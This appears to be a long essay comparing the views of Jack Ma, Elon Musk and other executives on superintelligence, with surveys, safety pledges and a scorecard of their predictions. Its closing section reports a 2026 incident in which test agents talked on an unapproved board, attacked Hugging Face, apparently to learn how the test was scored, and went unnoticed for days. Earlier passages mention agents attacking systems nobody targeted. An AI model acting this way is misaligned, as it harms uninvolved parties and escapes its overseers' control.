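In October 2014, Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He called AI humanity's biggest existential threat and asked for some regulatory oversight. Newspapers still reprint the line, most recently in Afifi-Sabet (2026).

Musk was more specific in July 2017, when he told American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Car accidents and faulty drugs harmed some people, he said, but AI could harm society as a whole, so governments should regulate it before a disaster. Musk didn't use this argument in Shanghai, though it directly answers Ma's argument that people learn from their mistakes.

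In August Musk signed an open letter asking the United Nations to act against autonomous weapons. In September, three months after Ma's remark about a third world war, Musk wrote on Twitter that the most likely cause of one was competition for superiority in AI between countries, including China and Russia. He added that governments didn't need to follow normal laws and would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary".

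Two years later Musk shared a stage with officials of one of those governments and mentioned none of this. He may have been tactful towards his hosts, but he may also have lost hope of persuading anyone. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic. This may explain why he told Ma only that he hoped the machines would be nice.

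Musk's prediction in Shanghai reflected a view he had held publicly for five years. But he did not mention during the debate that he also wanted governments to regulate AI.

### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced xAI in July, and the company released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

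An obvious criticism of Musk is that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. He answered in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well. He said xAI would make a system that sought the truth above all. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of it.

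The first half of his answer is reasonable. A person can think a race is dangerous, fail to stop it, and join it in the hope of steering it. OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had used much the same argument in 2015. But everyone in the race can make this argument, and each new company makes the race faster.

The second half is weaker, because interest is a poor guarantee of kindness. Biologists find mice very interesting and kill them by the million.

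If Musk joined the AI race to make it safer, xAI should have been more careful than its competitors, but there is little evidence that it was. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The same week, xAI released a new version of Grok without the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish with a major model, and researchers at both companies publicly criticised the omission.

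Musk's support for a bill called SB 1047 is better evidence of his sincerity. The bill would have required companies that trained the largest models in California to write and follow safety plans. Musk backed it in August 2024, although it would have covered xAI. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Musk had also been warning about AI for nine years before he owned an AI company, so it is hard to dismiss his warnings as a way to promote one.

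Musk's later warnings are harder to separate from his interests. He sued OpenAI, a competitor, in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose as a non-profit. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI would "kill us all", which helped explain why OpenAI's purpose mattered. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reported that he lost the case in May and had put the chance of AI killing everyone at between 10% and 20%.

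That estimate is the strongest reason to question Musk about xAI. If he means it, he is building something he thinks has at least a one in ten chance of ending humanity. Only the belief that it would be worse without him could justify that. In August 2026 he was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of Musk's reason.

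### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to slow, but not stop, the improvement of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. He proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees and coordinating the pace among companies and governments.

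Amodei gave the example of a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026).

Musk reposted the essay an hour later with three words, "Dario is right", and no promise of his own. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* counted him among the executives who had called for a slowdown, which overstates what he wrote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed with Amodei, but he promised to let in independent evaluators.

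In *Dario Is Right*, the commentator Grech (2026) argued that Musk gave up nothing by posting the three words. Within two days, President Trump rejected the idea of pacing AI, and by 17 September, Grech wrote, neither Musk nor Altman had defended it. The post is still consistent with what Musk had said since 2014, and he doesn't often agree publicly with a competitor. But it's weak evidence that he would slow his own company down, particularly since slower progress at the frontier gives any company behind the leaders time to catch up.

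Musk was less clear in November, when Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He answered, "It's a Brave New World", according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026). In 2023 he had signed a letter asking for a pause. By the time Ansari asked for one, he had spent about $250 million supporting Republican candidates for Congress, and the Republican president opposed slowing AI down.

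Musk's other statements that autumn ranged from pessimistic to optimistic. On 19 October he wrote that very persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people, possibly including him, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) reported. On 7 November he told the investor Ron Baron that superintelligence would more than satisfy every human need, with very high incomes for everyone and better health care than anyone can get today, according to Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô*.

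These two statements are consistent, because Musk has long thought that AI could turn out very well or very badly. In Shanghai, too, he had talked about what would follow if the future with AI was "benevolent". But he also sells AI, which gives him a commercial reason to offer an investor the hopeful version.

On 22 November Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived. He named no model and gave no evidence, and Yann LeCun replied that cars still couldn't drive themselves in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). If Musk believed this, the danger he had described for 12 years was now present, yet he welcomed his readers to the "singularity", the point at which AI far exceeds human abilities.

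In a Tablet Magazine interview shortly afterwards, Liel Leibovitz returned to Musk's old comparison and asked whether America would still matter if superintelligence made people look like small tribes of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people should try to build American values, such as freedom of thought and action, into AI, and added that "those values are not worldwide", according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). In Shanghai he had talked about humanity and machines, and called China the future.

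## Whether Ma and Musk spoke for Chinese and American executives

In Shanghai, Ma was calm about AI and Musk was worried, but two people can't show that executives in their countries generally felt the same way. Suppose half the executives in each country feared superintelligence. Someone who picked one executive from each at random would still get a calm Chinese executive and a worried American a quarter of the time (½ × ½). If only one Chinese executive in ten was worried, and half the Americans still were, the chance of that pairing would rise to 45% (9/10 × ½). Even such a large national difference makes the pairing less than twice as likely, so the pairing is weak evidence of one.

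The organisers wanted famous speakers. Musk was famous partly for his warnings about AI, so he was bound to be more worried than most American executives, and he grew up in South Africa. He had also helped found an AI laboratory, while Ma had built a shopping and payments business. That difference alone might have made two men from the same country disagree as much.

Ma was speaking in English, his second language, which makes his position even harder to determine. He used "smart" for computers at Davos and for people in Shanghai, so some of what sounds like a doctrine may only reflect his choice of English words.

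Chinese executives also had to watch what they said, more so after the debate. Afra, a writer on Chinese technology, described in the newsletter ChinaTalk how founders grew afraid of saying the wrong thing in public after Ma's 2020 speech and the halt to Ant's listing. Wang Xing, who ran the delivery company Meituan, drew scrutiny for posting a Tang-dynasty poem that some people read as criticism of the state. An executive who says nothing about the dangers of AI may be unworried or just careful. But Chinese leaders have also warned about AI, so fear of the authorities can't fully explain the executives' calm.

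### The quarrel among Americans

Musk had been arguing with other American executives for years before he met Ma. On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited him to dinner in Palo Alto with two of the company's leading AI researchers and two other executives, who tried to persuade him that he was wrong about the dangers of AI. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times report, quotes Musk as telling them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk telephoned one of the researchers, Yann LeCun, to ask for the names of good AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

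The argument became public in July 2017. In a live video, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios. He thought that panic so early in AI's development could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

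Zuckerberg was about as optimistic as Ma, and for a better reason. He argued that the fear was premature and harmful, which could be true even if people can build something smarter than themselves. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for ten years, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2018 that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI. Ma complained about Europe's worries at the same conference a year later.

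Many American researchers agreed with Zuckerberg. At Amazon's private conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, said that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument", and that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He was exaggerating, since Metz also reported that the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought the methods behind AlphaGo offered a path to superintelligence, and both laboratories had safety teams. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind in London, considered both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme. He thought the threat was decades away and that researchers should use that time to prepare.

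Musk did have one prominent ally in American business, Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. In March 2015 the two appeared together at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference on the Chinese island of Hainan, where Gates recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed them, so Musk had already discussed the danger of AI in public with a Chinese technology executive four years before he met Ma.

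### Baidu, Tencent and Kai-Fu Lee

In 2015 Andrew Ng made the best-known joke against Musk's position, comparing worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. His opinion is hard to classify as Chinese or American, because he was then Baidu's chief scientist but had taught at Stanford and helped start Google's deep-learning work.

Li was more careful than Ma. In May 2018, at a conference in Guiyang, he proposed four principles for AI, the first being that it should be safe and controllable. He also said that AI's value lay in helping people learn and grow, not in surpassing or replacing them. Li was describing what engineers ought to build, whereas Ma claimed that they couldn't build anything else, which would make such a principle unnecessary.

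Pony Ma, who ran Tencent and is no relation to Jack, spoke at the first WAIC in September 2018 and asked for AI that people could understand, control, use and rely on. Tencent later published what TechNode (2019), a site about Chinese technology, considered the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles in China. Control was a familiar theme among Chinese executives before 2019. But ordinary software, such as a search engine or a payment system, can also get out of control, and neither Li's principles nor Pony Ma's amount to a warning about superintelligence.

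Kai-Fu Lee's outlook was the closest to Jack Ma's, and he knew much more about the technology. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) he argued that superintelligence was remote and that lost jobs were the real danger. He estimated that within 10 to 20 years machines would be technically able to do 40% to 50% of American jobs. Like Ma, he thought machines would lack love. Lee was born in Taiwan, went to school and university in the United States, and worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google before he became an investor in Beijing, so he is also a poor example of a typical Chinese or American executive.

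At least one executive in China agreed with Musk's forecast. Wu Gansha, a former head of Intel's research centre there, wrote in his essay "Race with the Machine: Win or Die" that he expected machine intelligence to eventually surpass people. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a paper on AI engineering in China, cites his essay but reaches a much gentler conclusion. It attributes the calm of Chinese industry partly to Confucian ideas of moderation and harmony, which Wu presumably also grew up with, though they hadn't reassured him. Under these ideas, people and AI could coexist without either replacing the other.

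### The Chinese principles of 2019

On 25 May 2019, three months before the debate, a group of Chinese universities and institutes and an industrial alliance involving Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The last principle, "Long-term Planning", addresses Musk's subject directly. It calls for continued research on the possible dangers of AGI and superintelligence, and says strategic designs should ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. Elsewhere, the *Principles* call for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

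An alliance that included Ma's own company had thus endorsed research into the risks of superintelligence shortly before he told Musk that people could never create anything smarter than themselves. The endorsement shows that superintelligence was a respectable subject in Beijing by then. A Chinese executive who wanted to express Musk's fear in 2019 could have quoted a document backed by Peking and Tsinghua universities. But the endorsement doesn't show that anyone senior at Alibaba was worried. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a company can support a principle through an alliance without its chairman reading it. The principle was also not binding, and TechNode noted that the document lacked concrete steps for putting it into practice.

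The central government's version was vaguer. On 17 June a committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles, which New America's *Translation* (2019) put into English. Zeng also sat on that committee, as did Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, and Lee reportedly sent written advice. The eighth principle is to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The terms AGI and superintelligence don't appear in the text, perhaps because the committee thought them too speculative or too obscure for an official document.

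American officials were no bolder. In an October 2016 report on AI, the White House advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. The difference that people saw between the two countries on the Shanghai stage is hard to find in their government documents up to 2019.

### What AI researchers expected

Nobody appears to have surveyed Chinese and American executives about superintelligence. The closest survey from before the debate covered machine-learning researchers, and its results contradict the idea that Ma's scepticism was typically Chinese.

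*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. The figure was 30 years among researchers who took their first degree in Asia and 74 among those who took it in North America. For China and the United States, it was 28 and 76 years.

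Researchers educated in China thus expected machines to surpass people within a generation, while Ma said it would never happen. On this question they were much closer to Musk than their American colleagues were. The gap was uneven, however, as the answers about particular jobs show:

| When machines could do the work | North America | Asia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 74 years | 30 years | 44 years |
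| Every occupation | 169 years | 104 years | 64 years |
| AI researcher | 124 years | 109 years | 15 years |
| Surgeon | 41 years | 31 years | 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Lorry driver | 10.6 years | 10.2 years | 0.4 years |

The figures count years from 2016. Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents lived and worked elsewhere, so the "Chinese" answers include those of people who had spent years in American laboratories. Only 21% of the survey's respondents worked in industry.

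The wording of the question also mattered more than the region. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* gave a combined answer of 45 years, while those asked when machines could take over every *occupation* gave 122, although the two questions are logically very similar. That 77-year gap is much larger than the 44-year gap between Asians and North Americans. The survey is good evidence that the two groups answered differently, but that doesn't make 30 or 74 years a carefully considered national forecast.

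The 30-year and 74-year figures are also only about timing. They don't show how worried respondents were, since a person can expect superintelligence soon and look forward to it. Across all regions, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to a bad long-run outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

### Chinese fears in the surveys

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the results of an open questionnaire run in China between May and July 2021, which collected 1,032 valid answers. The paper uses "strong AI" to mean both AGI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 68.41% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13% thought people should develop it.

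If the same people answered both questions, at least 45.5% of them (68.41 + 77.13 − 100) wanted to build something they thought could threaten human existence. About 69% of respondents also believed that strong AI could live in harmony with people. Respondents probably took "poses an existential risk" to mean that disaster was possible, not that it was likely.

The researchers shared the online questionnaire through WeChat, China's main messaging app, so their own contacts and people already interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Only 14.15% of the participants were AI scholars, and another 14.73% did technical work in AI research and development. The largest group, 38.47%, came from other professions. The 63 participants with honours from Chinese scientific bodies were slightly more worried than the rest, at 72.13%, but AI professionals as a whole were less worried than people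 outside the field.

Zeng and Sun concluded that their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. Grace and colleagues had found the opposite five years earlier. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but their conflicting results are a good reason not to assume a fixed Chinese view of when strong AI will arrive.

Chinese students were less worried about extinction. *Survey* (2024), by two researchers affiliated with Peking University, covered 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3% wanted the government to regulate it. Around half agreed that AI would eventually be more intelligent than people, which Ma had ruled out. When the researchers asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change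 and pandemics. Yet among the dangers of AI, the students ranked existential risk third, after surveillance and misinformation. These are China's two most selective universities, so their students may go on to run its companies but are hardly typical of the country.

Public polls mostly measure enthusiasm for AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported Ipsos polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. A survey by University College London found that fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, and about a third expected it to create more high-skilled work, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). These answers are close to Ma's view of jobs, but neither result concerns superintelligence. Zeng and Sun's respondents show that people can welcome AI's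 benefits and still fear a catastrophe, so these results don't show whether Chinese people fear one less than Americans do.

The Chinese polls also miss many people. Ipsos warns that its samples in China are more urban, better educated and better off than the population. In the London survey, 96% of the Chinese respondents said they used AI at work every week, which suggests the sample included very few farmers, building workers or pensioners. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but it didn't cover China.

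### Alibaba after Ma

In 2025 Ma's company adopted the forecast he had called impossible. On 24 September Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive and one of its 18 founders, told the company's yearly conference in Hangzhou that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has an English transcript. Wu described three stages. In the first, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, which he said was the current stage, it assists people by using tools and carrying out tasks. In the third, it surpasses them because it learns directly from the physical world and improves its own training and design without waiting for engineers.

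The third stage is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but Wu left out Good's condition that people must be able to keep the machine under control. He asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He expected superintelligence to cure diseases and find new materials, and imagined each person having 100 AI chips running for them around the clock. He said every technological revolution had created new demands, much as Ma had told Musk that every one had created new jobs.

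Wu had therefore combined Musk's forecast with Ma's optimism. Afra called the speech the first in which a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. She wrote that Chinese technologists were practical and talked constantly about AGI without believing in it, and that China had no equivalent of the American and British figures who combine deep technical knowledge with frightening visions of the future. ChinaTalk's editor thought Wu seemed sincere, but pointed out that Alibaba's share price had jumped and that investors were rewarding companies with large AI plans. Alibaba also sells computing power, which superintelligence would need in large amounts.

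A year later, on 22 September 2026, Wu went further and said that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much "thinking" as all of humanity, up from less than 3% at the time. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* also reported his claim that the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, had made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, by which he meant models that find their own weaknesses, design experiments and produce the data to train themselves further. Wu presented this to customers as good news, but ten days earlier Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons for his appeal to slow down.

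### Promises and signatures

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to American ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to say in advance what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Most were American or European, but one was Zhipu AI, from Beijing. MiniMax, from Shanghai, and 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, joined later, but Alibaba did not.

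In December 2024 Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and a dozen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments that the country's AI industry alliance had drawn up. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and support research into the safety of advanced AI. Such promises are easy to make in either country. Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments and a year later released a new Grok without a safety report.

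Personal signatures are better evidence of what people think. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who were running the leading American-owned laboratories, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The best-known Chinese signatories were academics, including Zeng and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor who had been president of Baidu.

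The pattern was similar in Beijing in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists drafted a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. According to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), the participants included Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Zhang Hongjiang, a former software executive and founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. That summer, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, concluded that Chinese discussion of AI safety had shifted significantly within two years. For most of the previous five years, it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of an AI catastrophe.

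WAIC later gave more attention to the worry about losing control of AI that Musk had brought to Shanghai in 2019. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned the conference about machines more intelligent than people and compared developing them to raising a tiger cub. Li Qiang, who had spoken about openness and market access at the 2019 opening as Shanghai's party secretary, returned as China's premier and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. In June 2026 Li told business leaders in Dalian that they could not ignore the growing risk of "losing control of technology", as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reported. Xi Jinping attended WAIC that July, and the day before it opened, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the organisation Li had proposed.

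### The dispute over speed in 2026

When Amodei asked the industry in September 2026 to slow down, Altman and Musk supported him and Chinese officials attacked the idea. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. Although the split resembled the Shanghai debate, with countries in place of the two men, a Chinese executive could reject that plan while fully agreeing with Amodei about the danger.

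In September, the state-owned China Daily called the American appeals "self-serving" and compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day, a Chinese standards body warned in a new safety framework that recursive self-improvement might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. In February, China Daily had run a long interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng argued for putting safety first (China Daily, *Superintelligence development*, 2026). The editors seem to have objected in September mainly to the person making the appeal and his other aims.

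Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had made a subtler version of the same complaint, arguing that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) was cruder, attributing the calls for restraint to an "ulterior motive" of keeping the market. It had a point about conduct, since the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, and Wu's optimism also benefited Alibaba.

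NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relayed a Nikkei Asia report, says that Chinese companies didn't slow down but released 16 models in a single month, and that a DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's proposal because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His objection is to American control of the technology and has little to do with its safety.

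Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in Shanghai that American developers, with their enormous computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese developers couldn't yet. He thought that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they ran into such risks themselves, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. Unlike Ma, Xu didn't dismiss the danger. His conclusion is still odd, because Chinese developers don't need to speed up to learn about risks that American developers have already noticed. It makes more sense as a statement about rivalry, since Huawei makes most of the Chinese chips that a faster pace would require, and Xu was unlikely to ask his customers to wait.

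On 30 November Amodei and Altman published further essays, and both said their companies had slowed some internal work. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei now wanted a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

### How far executives have moved

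Executives in both countries have moved towards Musk's forecast. Wu's speeches are the clearest Chinese example. Zuckerberg, who had once tried over dinner to talk Musk out of his fears, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. He was nevertheless building it, and promised that everyone would have their own. Few, if any, heads of large AI companies in either country now repeat Ma's claim that people can't make anything smarter than themselves.

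Musk's fear has spread more unevenly. By 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were saying publicly that the most powerful systems were improving too fast for safety. None of the largest American technology companies had said this in 2019. The change is partly due to new people leading the industry. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were already worried, and Altman had helped Musk found OpenAI for the same stated reason. As their companies grew, their opinions came to count as the industry's, so fewer American executives changed their minds than the headlines suggest. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, had not changed his. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about the subject.

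No head of a leading Chinese company is known to have said that AI could end humanity. In public, Chinese executives remain closer to Ma's calm view, and Xu's remark is about as far as any of them has gone. Chinese scientists and officials have moved further from Ma's view, but they don't want to slow the whole field. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, another government-linked expert, said that AI was an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable natural force. He recommended civil aviation as a model, because strict safety rules and mandatory accident reports haven't prevented progress there.

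This is Ma's argument that people correct their mistakes, made much stronger by adding institutions to do the correcting. It depends on people noticing the mistakes in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He also cautioned that the companies building the leading models might not know when a model was about to cross the limits they had set for it.

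## How their predictions have fared since 2019

Ma and Musk gave hardly any dates in Shanghai. They put a limit of 20 to 30 years on their claims about population and long life, but otherwise Musk said "soon", "eventually" and "down the road", and Ma said "never". Something that will happen eventually can't be proved wrong by waiting, and something that will never happen can't be proved right. Late in 2026 their main predictions stood as follows:

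| Claim | Deadline | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: machines will surpass people "in every single way" | "Soon" | Tests taken by both models and people | Undecided |
| Ma: people can never make anything smarter than themselves | None | The same tests | Contradicted in some fields, too vague to test in others |
| Musk: AI will write its own software | "Eventually" | Share of code and of research done by AI | Partly borne out |
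| Musk: writing AI software will probably be the last job | None | Employment by occupation | Undecided, early signs against |
| Ma: there will be no AI professionals | None | Hiring and pay | Contradicted so far |
| Ma: machines can't control people | None | Incidents with AI agents | Undecided |
| Ma: a 12-hour working week | None | Average weekly hours | Contradicted so far |
| Ma: there will be enough jobs | None | Employment studies | Borne out so far |
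| Ma: China's population will fall ever faster | 2039 | Births and deaths | Borne out so far |
| Musk: population collapse will be the world's biggest problem | 2039 | United Nations projections | Undecided for China, unlikely for the world |
| Ma: people will live to 100 or 120 | 2039 to 2049 | Life expectancy | Undecided, far behind |
| Musk: implants will let people keep up with AI | None | Neuralink's trials | Undecided, far behind |

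### Machines and people on the same tests

When Musk said that people would be "far, far surpassed", the best-known language model was GPT-2. The American research group METR measures a model by the longest task it can finish in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly 30,000 times as long, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure anything beyond that reliably. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure doesn't apply to every kind of work.

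Musk's predictions have held up best in mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test by the research institute Epoch AI, contains problems that can take specialists weeks. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected them in between. The errors may explain part of the low first score, but they can't explain the high score on the corrected test.

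OpenAI later published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

The best evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The best model six months earlier had scored 0.5%.

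The foundation also ran Astra with features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game, and Astra then scored 99.9%. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models because it treats them all alike. It is less clear which setup is fairer for comparing a model with people, since human players have their own ways of remembering what they have tried. The remaining gap may therefore come more from the software around the model than from the model itself. The foundation still said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

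Ma would probably have called mathematics and puzzles "clever", while persuasion is closer to what he called street-smart. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Judgement in research is a better example for Ma's view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

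Musk's "every single way" claim was still untrue in 2026, though it had far fewer exceptions than in 2019. Ma was right that machines would be "much more clever", but his claim that people could not make something smarter than themselves has fared worse than Musk's. It is now false in mathematics if solving problems that defeat most mathematicians counts as smart, and no result could contradict it if only wisdom of the heart counts.

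### Who writes the software

Musk had predicted that AI would eventually write its own software. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company sells Claude for programming.

The share of code an AI writes is also an incomplete measure of who does the work, because a person can decide what the code should do without typing any of it. Anthropic's second measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, is better for this purpose. It rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so outsiders should treat the number with caution.

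OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

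More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful software either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Musk was thus right about the direction of change, which has come sooner than "eventually" suggested. He may have been wrong about the order. He expected programming to outlast other work, but AI took over much of the typing of code while hardly affecting nursing or plumbing. Directing AI research could still be among the last jobs to be automated, which may be closer to what he meant.

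Almost nobody noticed Ma's prediction about careers in AI. Reading out a question on the subject, he said, "I don't think we will have professional of AI in the future," according to the text that Boreham and Ding published. Six years later, Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers more than $100 million each.

### Agents outside their authorization

Ma called it "impossible" for machines to control people. In 2026 several companies had trouble controlling their machines.

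The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR investigated OpenAI's side of the incident and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

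Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

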